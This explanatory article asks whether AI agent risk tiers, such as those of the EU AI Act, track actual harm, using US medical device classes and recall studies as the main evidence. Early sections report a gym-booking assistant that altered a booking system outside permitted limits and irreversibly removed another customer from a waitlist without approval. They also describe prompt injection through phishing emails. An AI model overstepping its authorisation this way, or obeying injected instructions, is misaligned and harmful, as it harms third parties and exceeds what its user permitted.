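# Do risk tiers for AI agents track the harms that occur?

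## Risk tiers, AI agents and the tests of whether a tier tracks harm

A risk tier is a category that a regulator or organisation assigns to a system, usually before anyone uses it, to determine how strict the system's controls will be. The best-known scheme for artificial intelligence is the European Union's AI Act, which has four tiers. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes them. The Act bans systems of unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems only after a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. Makers of most chatbots and image generators mainly have to disclose that a machine is at work, and makers of spam filters have almost no duties. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

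Regulators sort systems into tiers because scrutiny takes money and time, and they want to direct it where it prevents the most harm. This works only if the tiers track harm. Nobody knows whether they do for AI agents, since no published study appears to have compared the tiers of an agent scheme with the harm that agents in each tier went on to cause. The closest substitute is medical devices, which US regulators sort into classes and whose recalls they record.

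Under the AI Act, a system's tier depends mostly on what the system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside assessor to check, or it can have one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The provider makes this assessment itself, based on the purpose it has stated, and national authorities supervise. The provider can complete the assessment without consulting any data on past harm. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

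### What an agent can do that a chatbot cannot

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a command line, a mailbox or a payment service. If a system only produces text, such as a draft email, a person has to act on it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, attributes this difference to an agent's connection to other software, which lets it plan and act without a human stepping in each time. The boundary is blurry, so anyone counting agents has to decide where to draw it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) includes a system only if it can do most tasks independently, leaving critical decisions to a person. In practice, that means the system must have write access to a computer and be able to choose tools.

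Suppose a small firm connects an agent to its office manager's account. The agent reads her mail, edits files on the shared drive and sends messages in her name. How dangerous the agent is depends largely on three attributes.

One is its delegated authority, meaning what the agent is able and permitted to do on someone's behalf, including through credentials it can reach. The office manager may only want it to send meeting invitations. But if her account also lets it write to every customer, or if a file on the drive contains the password to the firm's bank account, the agent's authority includes that access too. The six agencies say that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, and one of their examples of excessive privileges is an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

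Data access is the information an agent can read, whether or not its task needs it. Here that includes salaries, contracts and anything else in the mailbox. Agents often get access and authority together, but they can have much of one and little of the other. An agent that reads everything but can only write summaries for the office manager has wide access and little authority, while an agent that pays invoices from a fixed list has little access and considerable authority.

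Connected actions have effects that pass through other tools, systems or agents, so several harmless steps can together produce a harmful result. For example, an agent might receive an email with a supplier's new bank details, update the supplier file and tell the accounts clerk that the file is up to date. Each step is routine, but if a fraudster wrote the email, the clerk's next payment to that supplier goes to the fraudster. Attackers can also hide instructions to the agent in a message, a technique known as prompt injection. The agencies describe phishing emails that cause a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

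An agent can also cause harm that nobody intended. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an assistant that was reserving gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The harm was small, but it fell on a third party, and most people would not put a gym-booking assistant in a top risk tier.

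### Device classes, recall classes and their opposite numbering

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes Class I devices as presenting minimal potential for harm, and Class III devices as those that sustain or support life, are implanted, or present a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. General controls, such as registration, labelling rules and good manufacturing practice, apply to all three classes unless a regulation exempts the device.

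The two main routes to market are 510(k) clearance and premarket approval (PMA). For 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in intended use, technology and, where needed, performance in tests. Most Class II devices and some Class I devices take this route; others, such as the elastic bandage, are exempt. Class III devices need PMA, which requires valid scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use.

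According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the agency has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into classes by the level of control needed to assure their safety and effectiveness. A class is not quite a forecast of harm, because a hazardous type with well-understood hazards might reasonably need less control than a milder type that engineers understand poorly. All products of the same type also share a class, whether they are well made or shoddy. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* page lists Class I as "low to moderate" risk and Class II as "moderate to high", so the risk labels overlap too.

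In a recall, a firm removes a product from the market. The FDA grades recalls with the same three numerals in the opposite order, according to its *Recalls Background and Definitions* page.

| Numeral | As a device class | As a recall class |
|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest risk; general controls | Most serious: a reasonable probability of serious health consequences or death |
| II | Moderate risk; general controls plus any special controls | Temporary or reversible consequences, or a remote probability of serious ones |
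| III | Highest risk; general controls plus PMA | Health consequences unlikely |

A Class III recall of a Class III device is the mildest kind of recall of the riskiest kind of device, because the two scales run in opposite directions. Agent schemes also differ in direction. The top tier is Tier 3 in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) but Tier 1 in *Recursive Governance* (2026). The terms "top tier", "bottom tier" and "most serious recall" are therefore safer than numbers.

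Recalls are also only a proxy for injuries. The most serious recall requires only a reasonable probability of grave harm, so a firm can, and ideally does, recall a product before it hurts anyone.

### Harm rates, capture and spread

"The tiers track harm" could mean at least three different things, and a scheme can succeed at one while failing at the others.

The most obvious is that harm rates rise from the bottom tier to the top:

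harm rate of a tier = harmful events in the tier ÷ exposure in the tier

Exposure might be the number of devices on the market or the number of days that agents have run. A separate matter is capture, the share of all harm that the top tier accounts for:

capture = harmful events from top-tier systems ÷ all harmful events

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A company runs 10,000 agents for a year and puts 100 of them in its top tier. Each harmful agent causes one harmful event.

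| | Agents | Harmful agents | Harm rate | Share of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 100 | 10 | 10% | about 9% |
| Lower tiers | 9,900 | 99 | 1% | about 91% |
| All | 10,000 | 109 | 1.09% | 100% |

Judged by harm rates, the scheme is excellent: a top-tier agent is ten times as likely to cause harm. Yet about 91% of the harmful agents sit below the top tier, simply because there are so many agents down there. If *s* is the top tier's share of all agents and *k* is the ratio of its harm rate to the rate below it, then:

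capture = *sk* ÷ (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

With *s* at 0.01 and *k* at 10, this gives 0.1 ÷ 1.09, or about 9%. For a tier of this size to capture half the harm, its agents would have to be 99 times as risky as the rest. The company could instead enlarge the tier, to one agent in eleven if the tenfold ratio held, but it probably wouldn't hold, since the newcomers would presumably be less risky than the agents already there. (Putting every agent in the top tier gives a capture of 100% and sorts nothing, so a capture figure means little without the size of the tier beside it.)

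This affects where to spend effort. Perfect controls on the top tier would prevent 10 harmful events, about the same as the 9.9 prevented by cutting harm in the lower tiers by a tenth. The top-tier controls might still be the better choice because they have to cover only 100 agents instead of 9,900, but on their own they would not prevent most of the harm.

Epidemiologists have long known this pattern. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* recounts Geoffrey Rose's point that many people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than the few at high risk. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024) applied published risk scores to a cohort of 30,387 people in Norfolk, England, with 29 years of linked health records, and counted the dementia cases that arose at least five years after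 the start. At best, people in the top tenth of scores accounted for 16.0% of later cases, and those in the top fifth for 31.9%. The highest rate in any top-tenth group was 235 cases per 1,000 people, compared with 125 per 1,000 in the whole cohort. One looser cut-off caught 86.2% of cases, but it labelled 68.5% of the cohort high-risk, and the rate in that group fell to 157 per 1,000.

Unlike harms involving dementia patients, harms involving AI agents vary enormously in size, which could justify a small top tier even if it captures few of the events. If each top-tier event in the invented example caused 100 times the loss of an event lower down, the top tier would account for about 91% of the losses but only 9% of the events. Since risk includes severity, a fair test should report the top tier's share of both events and losses where the data allow it.

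Averages can also conceal a lot of variation inside a tier. Take the 9,900 lower-tier agents again. Perhaps each has a 1% chance of causing harm. Or perhaps 100 of them have a 50% chance and the other 9,800 have a 0.5% chance. Either way the company should expect 99 harmful agents, with identical harm rates and identical capture. In the latter case, though, the scheme has overlooked 100 agents that are five times as dangerous as those in its top tier. A standard measure of this is the share of variation in risk that the tiers explain:

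share explained = variance between tiers ÷ (variance between tiers + average variance within tiers)

The variance between tiers is the average squared distance of each tier's harm rate from the overall rate, weighted by tier size. The average variance within tiers is weighted the same way. If all agents in the same tier carry the same risk, the tiers explain all of the variation. With the 100 overlooked agents and equal risks within the top tier, the tiers explain about 3%.

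Nobody can observe an individual agent's probability of causing harm, so an investigator would split a tier by some attribute, such as whether agents can reach payment credentials, and compare the two groups' harm rates. This comparison requires a fair number of harmful events. Even the tenfold ratio above is based on 10 harmful agents in the top tier, and a 95% confidence interval for that tier's rate runs from about 5% to 18%. The measure of exposure also matters, because if top-tier agents ran for ten times as many hours as the others, their harm rate per hour would be no higher.

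### How controls and surveillance distort the figures

Suppose the data are plentiful and someone has counted exposure properly. The observed rates can still mislead, because the tier itself changes what happens to an agent and how closely people watch it:

observed harm rate = inherent rate × share of harm that controls fail to prevent × share of the remaining harm that someone detects

Inherent risk is the risk before controls, and residual risk is the risk that remains after them. Suppose top-tier agents have an inherent harm rate of 10%, lower-tier agents have one of 1%, and strict controls prevent nine-tenths of the harm in the top tier. Both tiers then show a harm rate of 1%. The company ranked its agents correctly and its controls worked, but an observer who saw only the equal rates might conclude that the tiers are worthless.

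Hospitals run into this with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the pressure never drops, the model seems to have exaggerated the danger. The models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore look the least accurate. One remedy is to use the model in some randomly chosen hospital units and withhold it from others, though such trials are often expensive, slow or unethical. A company could not sensibly test its tiers by removing the controls from its most dangerous agents, but it could compare agents just above a tier boundary with agents just below it, whose inherent risk should be nearly the same. Any difference in harm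 between the two groups would then mostly reflect the controls, provided that people monitored both groups equally closely.

Companies often don't detect harm equally well in every tier, and closer monitoring can make the top tier look riskier than it is. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) defines surveillance bias as a difference in how often a condition appears that comes from how people detect it, with no difference in the actual risk. Suppose a company records 10 cases of harm among 100 top-tier agents and 99 among 9,900 lower-tier agents, so the recorded rate is ten times higher in the top tier. If the company reviews every action of its top-tier agents but notices only a tenth of the harm that the others cause, the lower tiers' real total is 990 cases. The true rate is then 10% in both groups, the tenfold difference comes entirely from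 detection, and the top tier accounts for 1% of the harm.

The AI Act writes a difference of this kind into law. The Act's text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died, and then to investigate. The article puts no such duty on providers of lower-tier systems, so the reports it generates will come from high-risk systems regardless of how often serious incidents occur in each tier.

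Detection bias affects severe harms least. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, rank medical outcomes by how much recording them depends on someone looking for them. Deaths from any cause hardly depend on this, while headaches and fatigue depend on it a great deal. A similar ranking for AI agents would presumably run from a deleted customer database, which its owner will notice whatever the agent's risk tier, to an unnecessary look at a confidential file, which only a log review would reveal.

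As a check, Núñez and Matthews also recommend counting another outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that the same scrutiny would reveal. For agents, this might be mistakes by human staff that appear in the same logs. If reviewers also find more staff mistakes around top-tier agents, closer reading probably explains part of the gap in agent errors. The other outcome has to be detected in the same way as the harm. Núñez and Matthews criticize a study that used bone fractures as the check on diagnoses of high blood potassium, because a fracture is itself a reason to go to hospital, whereas high potassium usually shows up only in a blood test.

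## Whether medical device classes predicted recalls

Devices from the strictest review route had a higher recall rate than devices from the lighter route, though most recalls came from the lighter route because nearly all devices take it. For most of the 2010s, researchers who studied recalls reported that lightly reviewed devices were more dangerous, but most of them had looked only at recalled devices. The higher rate for strictly reviewed devices appeared once someone also counted the devices that stayed on the market.

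The FDA "clears" devices through the lighter 510(k) route and "approves" them through the stricter PMA route, which typically involves a clinical trial.

### Counting only the recalled devices

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined how the devices in the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) and approved 21 (19%). Another 8 (7%) were exempt from review, and the remaining four were counterfeits and other products outside the system. Zuckerman and her colleagues concluded that the review process needed reform.

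The 71% is a share of recalls, so it resembles a capture figure. It isn't the recall rate of cleared devices, which also depends on how many of those devices were never recalled.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, counted 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2017 and 310 that it approved, or about 91 to one. If both kinds were equally prone to serious recalls, the recalled devices should show roughly the same ratio. Zuckerman and colleagues found fewer than four cleared devices for each approved one. Their own figures therefore hint that firms recalled approved devices far more often, relative to their numbers. (The comparison is rough, because the devices in those recalls had reached the market over many earlier years, when the mix may have been different.)

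*An Analysis of Foot and Ankle Device Recalls* also makes this mistake. It finds that the overwhelming majority of recalled products came through the 510(k) route, and concludes from this that approved products are less likely to be recalled. Anyone who compared the risk of AI agent tiers by counting incidents, without knowing how many agents run in each tier, would be making the same error.

Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, analysed 48,402 clearances for the Institute of Medicine's review of the 510(k) route and found that 3,132 had been subject to a recall between 2003 and 2009. Of the devices that the FDA cleared in those years, 98.4% were free of recalls after one year and 92.6% after five. Maisel did not analyse approved devices over the same period, so there is no comparison to show whether that is a good record.

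Others compared the routes, using denominators of varying quality. Hall (2011), in *Written Statement*, told a Senate committee that more than 99.5% of submissions by each route, 510(k) and PMA, had not led to the most serious type of recall. (Hall, a law professor, also advised a national 510(k) coalition.) His denominator was the average number of submissions over ten years, scaled to five years. Zuckerman (2011), in *Written Statement of Diana Zuckerman, PhD*, had already objected to this method. The FDA turns down some submissions, firms never sell some of the devices it clears, and recently cleared devices have had little time to fail.

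A 2010 report by the Battelle Memorial Institute found serious recalls for 0.16% of cleared devices and 0.85% of approved ones, according to Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* The rate for approved devices was thus about five times as high, and this was published before Zuckerman's article. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, paid for the report, which was not peer reviewed. Zuckerman criticized this denominator as well, because it included devices that had left the market before 2005 or had never been sold. That flaw lowers both percentages, but it would explain the whole gap only if it inflated the count of cleared devices about five times as much as the count of approved ones.

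In 2016 Day and colleagues reported that orthopedic devices were 11.5 times as likely to be recalled if the FDA had cleared them rather than approved them. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices Are Dependent on the FDA Approval Process* gives the underlying counts for twenty large companies, which had 1,461 recalls for 8,202 cleared devices (17.8%) and 121 recalls for 7,789 approved ones (1.6%). But those companies cannot have had nearly as many approved devices as cleared ones if the FDA clears 91 devices for each one it approves. Dubin and colleagues suspect that the count of approved devices included supplements, which are requests to change an already approved device, such as by rewording its label or altering a part. The FDA treats a supplement as a modification and files any resulting recall under the original device. Counting supplements as devices would therefore add thousands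 of entries that can never show a recall, making the recall rate for approved devices look too low.

### Following every device from its first day on the market

Dubin and colleagues downloaded the records of every device that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017, left out supplements, and tracked recalls until the end of 2019. This gave each device between 2 and 12 years of follow-up. They counted multiple recalls of the same device on the same date as one.

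A device from 2008 had far longer to run into trouble than one from 2017, so raw percentages could mislead. Dubin and colleagues compared hazards instead. The hazard of recall at a given age is the rate at which devices of that age, with no recall so far, have their first one. A hazard ratio divides one group's hazard by the other's:

hazard ratio = hazard for approved devices ÷ hazard for cleared devices of the same age

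For any recall, the ratio was 2.74 (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44). For the most serious recalls, it was 7.30 (4.39 to 12.13), so in any given month an approved device with a clean record was about seven times as likely as a cleared device of the same age to have its first recall of that kind. The statistical model, Cox regression, assumes that this ratio stays constant as devices age. Dubin and colleagues checked this assumption and found only very minor departures from it, at very early and very late ages.

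A hazard ratio is not quite a ratio of probabilities. If it stays constant, it connects the two groups through a power:

share of approved devices without a recall = (share of cleared devices without a recall)^(hazard ratio)

After nine years, an estimated 87.4% of cleared devices had no recall. Raising 0.874 to the power 2.74 gives 0.69, so under the model about 31% of approved devices would have been recalled. The estimate from the records was 32.0%, so the model fits well.

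| | Cleared (510(k)) | Approved (PMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a most serious recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a most serious recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Share of the 232 devices with a most serious recall | 93% | 7% |

This table supports both of the competing conclusions. Approved devices had the most serious recalls at nearly seven times the rate of cleared devices, but 216 of the 232 affected devices were cleared. Devices that went through approval, the stricter route, made up 7% of those affected, much as the invented company's 100 top-tier agents caused about 9% of its incidents. Approved devices would need a rate 91 times that of cleared devices to account for half of those affected.

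The recall rate among cleared devices is also low in newer data. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway* reports a rate of 11 in 3,194, or 0.34%. Dubin and colleagues had earlier found 13 in 3,350, or 0.39%, for general and plastic surgery devices.

Zuckerman's reply to the objection about denominators doesn't depend on rates. She asked why, if the FDA thinks a device can kill when it fails, it didn't treat the device as high-risk from the start. She considered defibrillator failures and inaccurate diagnostic tests predictable problems. One of her examples was Abbott's glucose test strips, which came through the 510(k) route. In 2010 the company recalled 359 million of them, and the FDA pointed out that false readings could be fatal.

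Hall answered that if deadly bacteria contaminated a batch of tongue depressors, the FDA would rightly call for a recall of the most serious kind, but nobody would conclude that tongue depressors need clinical trials. Both examples are fair, and the disagreement is about which of them the typical recalled device resembles. Hall attributed a little over half of the most serious recalls to problems that arose after the device was on sale, such as manufacturing mistakes, which no earlier review could have caught. Kramer and colleagues call guesses about what a review would have found highly subjective.

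### How much of the gap comes from the devices

Part of the sevenfold ratio follows from the definitions. The FDA puts devices in the top class largely because their failure would be serious, and it grades recalls by how serious the consequences of a defect could be. A loose wire in a pacemaker is more likely to lead to a recall of the most serious grade than a loose wire in a powered wheelchair, even if the two makers were equally careless.

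Counts from Dubin and colleagues allow a rough split of the raw, nearly sevenfold gap into two factors. Approved devices were about 2.5 times as likely to have any recall. Among devices with a recall, approved ones were about 2.7 times as likely to have a most serious one (19% against 7%). The difference in how often recalls happen is more impressive because the definitions don't guarantee it.

Medical specialty explains a bit more of the gap. Over a third of the approved devices were cardiovascular, compared with 13% of the cleared ones, and cardiovascular devices had higher rates of serious recalls by either route. Among cardiovascular devices, 11 of 115 approved ones (9.6%) and 70 of 3,785 cleared ones (1.8%) had a most serious recall, a fivefold difference. Among all other devices, 5 of 195 approved ones (2.6%) and 146 of 24,461 cleared ones (0.6%) did, a fourfold difference. Dubin and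 colleagues included specialty in their model of all recalls but apparently not in their model of the most serious ones. Four or five times is therefore probably a better estimate than seven of the gap within a specialty, but it is uncertain because only 16 approved devices had a most serious recall.

A later study by Claudia See and colleagues again counted only recalls, looking at the most serious ones for cardiovascular devices from 2013 to 2022. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024), these 137 recalls affected 157 devices, of which the FDA had cleared 112 (71%) and approved 45 (29%). Zuckerman found the same percentage of cleared devices, but neither figure shows what share of all cleared or approved devices was recalled.

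The approved share in See's data differs sharply from that in Dubin's, where approved devices made up 14% of the cardiovascular devices with a most serious recall. Different counting rules may explain most of this difference. *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval with little to no clinical evidence*, in Cardiovascular Business, reports that 55.6% of See's approved devices were supplements. Without those, approved devices make up 20 of 132, or about 15%. The share of recalled devices that fall in the top tier can therefore double or halve depending on whether a modified product counts as a new one. The same question would also arise for an AI agent after each update.

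Controls and surveillance also distort these figures, in opposite directions. Clinical trials and inspections presumably remove some defects from approved devices before they are sold, which would make the gap in inherent risk wider than the gap in recalls. But the FDA monitors approved devices more closely once they are on sale, and closer monitoring finds more defects. The American College of Cardiology notes that about half of the approved devices in See's study had mandatory post-approval studies, while none of the cleared ones were under postmarket surveillance.

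But the gap grows with severity, which suggests that scrutiny isn't the main cause. If scrutiny were the whole explanation, the gap should be widest for minor defects, which tend to surface only when someone looks for them. This is weak evidence, given how the FDA grades recalls.

### The route is not the class

All of these comparisons are between routes to market, which only approximate the classes. In Maisel's data, more than 80% of cleared devices were Class II, about 10% were Class I, and just under 2% were Class III devices that had come through the lighter route. Class III devices made up 5.6% of the cleared devices with a recall and 1.7% of those without. That works out to a recall for nearly a fifth of cleared Class III devices, compared with about 6% of the rest. Because all of these devices took the same route, this is probably the most direct evidence that the class itself helps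 predict recalls.

Sorting by class also raises the top tier's share of the most serious recalls from 19% to about 30%. Kramer and colleagues point out that 13 of Zuckerman's 80 cleared devices belonged to Class III, nearly all of them automated external defibrillators. The higher figure adds these 13 to the 21 approved devices.

The recall studies compared the top and middle classes but have little data on the bottom one. Kramer and colleagues estimate that around two-thirds of newly marketed devices, including most of Class I, are exempt from formal FDA evaluation. None of the recall studies counted how many exempt devices were on the market, so the eight in Zuckerman's study can't be converted into a recall rate.

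### From recalls to injuries

A recall shows that someone found a defect and a firm acted on it, but not necessarily that a patient was injured. A count of recalls also gives each one the same weight, however serious the risk or the reported harm. Hall notes that the FDA has given its most serious grade to risks as low as 1 in 20,000. Cardiovascular Business reports that, among See's recalls that included safety reports, the median was 13.5 incidents and two injuries per recall. Four recalls came with reports of between 12 and 26 deaths.

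Recall grades can also rank harms in the wrong order. The recall of DePuy's ASR metal hip received only the middle grade, but Dubin and colleagues judge that the hip damaged public health far more than a surgical stapler that the FDA had cleared in the same year, whose recall received the most serious grade. From 2005 to 2009 firms issued 158 recalls of hip, knee and ankle implants, and the FDA gave none of them the most serious grade. According to Zuckerman, a patient who needs a replacement hip typically spends three to five days in hospital and at least six weeks on crutches or a walker. Since almost all orthopedic devices are cleared, studies of the most serious recalls probably understate the harm from devices below the top tier.

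Recall data can also miss possible harms from devices in the top tier. Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, was a Class III device, but its maker withdrew it without issuing a formal recall, so a study of recalls would miss it. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* describes ten reports of deaths from ten months of FDA data, though a report does not prove that the device caused the death.

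Maisel matched recalls against the reports of deaths and injuries that the FDA receives. Among cleared devices, those with a recall accounted for 34.0% of the reported injuries and 30.0% of the reported deaths, so most of the reported harm involved devices that had no recall. Maisel warns that the reports are incomplete and often misclassified, and he calls both recalls and reports "surrogate markers" of how reliable a device is.

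Recalls depend on those reports, which makes them slow as well as patchy. Kramer and colleagues describe how the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart, fractured more often than expected. The FDA had collected 679 reports about it without identifying a specific problem. The recall came three years after approval and three months after doctors published a series of cases. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that devices may have caused, but Zuckerman notes that doctors have no duty to tell their hospitals about them.

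Dubin and colleagues counted each clearance or approval as one device, whether the firm sold a few hundred units or many millions. The median recall in See's study covered 7,649 units, while the recall of Abbott's test strips covered 359 million. A recall rate per patient could therefore be very different from a rate per device. Heavy use also gives people more chances to notice a fault, and Dubin and colleagues could not adjust for how heavily each device was used. The FDA's reports can't be used to make that adjustment because, as *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* explains, the database contains no count of procedures. When Zuckerman asked how many of the reported deaths and injuries came from devices cleared through the 510(k) route, she was told the information was "not available".

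### Injuries after a device type changes class

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, later measured injuries directly, though to answer a slightly different question. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class, which loosens the rules for it. Rogers compared the change in reported deaths, hospitalizations and life-threatening events after each move with the change over the same years in similar device types that had not moved.

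Twelve device types that moved from Class III to Class II showed no consistent, statistically significant change, although hospitalizations may have risen in the preferred comparison. For device types that moved from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71%. Deaths may have fallen too, but there were only 0.2 a year per device type before the change.

Rogers uses liability to explain the surprising finding that looser rules made devices safer. Complying with the FDA's Class II rules had given firms a defence against lawsuits, and firms that lost this defence had more reason to prevent injuries. Consistent with this explanation, safety did not improve after a later round of reclassification in 2015, when firms had no such defence to lose.

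These results measure the effect of the controls, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the classes rank devices correctly. If injuries stay level after the rules loosen, the device type may have been in too high a class, or the strict rules may have done little to prevent injuries. Either way, strict review does not seem to have been preventing a large amount of harm in the types that the FDA chose to move.

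Rogers adjusted for use where possible by dividing the number of serious events by the number of medical procedures that involve the device. Rogers could do this for 15 of the types that moved from Class II to Class I, and the decline remained after the adjustment. Only three of the types leaving Class III could be matched to procedures, too few for the same adjustment. So there are still no injury rates that account for use at the boundary where Dubin and colleagues compared recalls.

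Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version, questions the injury data. The FDA's database added reports from hospitals and other facilities in 1991 and from manufacturers in 1996, so the years before and after a reclassification may not be comparable. The figures adjusted for use begin in 1996 and should be less affected, but that leaves only about two years of data before the 1998 round of reclassifications. Fiedler also doubts that the results for Class III apply widely, because the device types that moved down had very different profiles from those that stayed. The results don't show what would happen to patients if the FDA reviewed pacemakers the way it reviews powered wheelchairs.

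## What predicted recalls among devices in the same class

Recall rates vary about as much within a device class as between classes. Among approved devices, which belong to Class III, those that sustain life had the most serious type of recall at about five times the rate of the others. Recall rates also vary among cleared devices, most of which are Class II. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, sorted cleared devices into eight groups and found recall rates from 4.1% for lasers and other energy devices to 14.6% for implants, although the implant group had only 41 devices. A few features known before a device goes on sale help predict these differences, but the most credible statistical model that combines them is only moderately accurate.

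### Approved devices

*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. Craven (2026) reports the results in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. By July 2025, 68 of the devices (35.2%) had had a serious recall, including 20 (10.4% of all the devices) with a recall of the FDA's most serious grade.

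The best predictor was whether the device supports or sustains life. Of the life-sustaining devices, 23.3% had a recall of the most serious grade, compared with 4.5% of the others. These percentages imply that life-sustaining devices made up 31% of the sample but 14 of the 20 devices with such a recall. A tier based on this feature alone would capture 70% of those 20 devices. Part of the gap between the two groups again follows from how the FDA grades recalls. For all serious recalls, the gap was much smaller, at 46.7% against 30.1%.

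Devices tested in weaker trials also had more of the most serious recalls. The rate was 33.3% for devices whose main trial had no control group, 12.4% for those compared with a control group from another time, and 6.3% for those with a control group in the same trial. Better trials might not have prevented the recalls, because firms may skip control groups mostly where patients are very ill or have no alternative treatment, and devices for such patients could be riskier anyway.

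Devices that had to be studied after approval also had more serious recalls (40.0%, compared with 22.6% for other devices), though closer monitoring may explain part of the difference.

Mooghali and colleagues found few other predictors. For example, neither a "breakthrough" designation nor a meeting of outside advisers was significantly associated with serious recalls. But the study included only 193 devices, so a feature shared by half of them would have to change the rate of serious recalls by 13 or 14 percentage points to reach statistical significance. Some of the other features may have smaller effects that the study did not detect.

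Most of the recalls (71.7%) had causes that were present before approval, most often in the design or the choice of parts. Hall attributed just over half of an earlier set of recalls to problems that arose after sale, but his set consisted mainly of cleared rather than approved devices, so both findings may be right. Reviewers may still have been unable to find the defects that were present before approval, because the main trials followed patients for a median of six to nine months and the median recall came 2.6 years after approval.

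### Changes to approved devices

Most approved devices are changed after approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 devices that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, the FDA had approved 10,776 supplements to them, a median of 2.5 per device per year. Firms had recalled 97 of the devices (26.0%), some of them repeatedly, including one heart pump that was recalled 26 times.

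Each additional supplement per year went with a 28% higher hazard of recall (hazard ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.44). For the most serious recalls the figure was 32% (1.32, 1.06 to 1.64). Both estimates allow for medical specialty and for the number of major supplements. (The model used the square root of the cumulative count, so the percentages are a rough guide to the size of the effect, not a fixed increase for every supplement.)

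The FDA sorts supplements by risk, much as it sorts devices. Only the riskiest type, the panel-track supplement, requires clinical data, and it made up 1.2% of all supplements. About two-thirds of all supplements were notices of manufacturing changes, such as a new way to sterilise a part. The number of panel-track supplements did not predict recalls once the model included the total number of supplements. Dubin and colleagues suggest that the clinical data may have offered some protection. However, there were only 132 panel-track supplements, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

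The system for sorting design changes looks less reliable. Firms made 61% of them through a faster route for minor changes, yet design was the most common cause of recalls and accounted for 23 of the 43 most serious ones. The HeartMate II, another heart pump, shows how a change might lead to a recall. In 2010 the FDA approved a supplement that altered the "bend relief", a part at one end of the pump. Two years later the pump had a recall in the most serious class because bend reliefs were coming loose. The Sprint Fidelis defibrillator wire also reached the market as a supplement, in its case to a device from the mid-1990s.

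This doesn't prove that changes cause recalls. Doctors may use some devices far more than others, which gives their makers more reasons to modify them and more chances to find faults. A firm that finds a fault may also file a supplement to fix it, in which case the fault came before the change. The FDA's database rarely contains enough detail to link a particular recall to a particular supplement.

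### Cleared devices and what they descend from

In the 510(k) process, a manufacturer compares a new device to an older one, called its predicate. Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024) explain in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* that the manufacturer must cite at least one predicate and may cite several, for instance to combine features from different devices. A predicate can be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved from Class III to a lower class, or one that the FDA cleared by comparison with an even older device.

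Chains of predicates can therefore become very long. Dhawan and colleagues report that 97% of the surgical meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 trace back to six devices from before 1976. One old mesh, the Mersilene, has 183 descendants, according to *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, and the FDA's website has no information about the Mersilene's safety and efficacy.

A firm may cite a predicate that has had a recall of the most serious type. The firm doesn't have to disclose even an ongoing recall of the predicate, according to the University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*.

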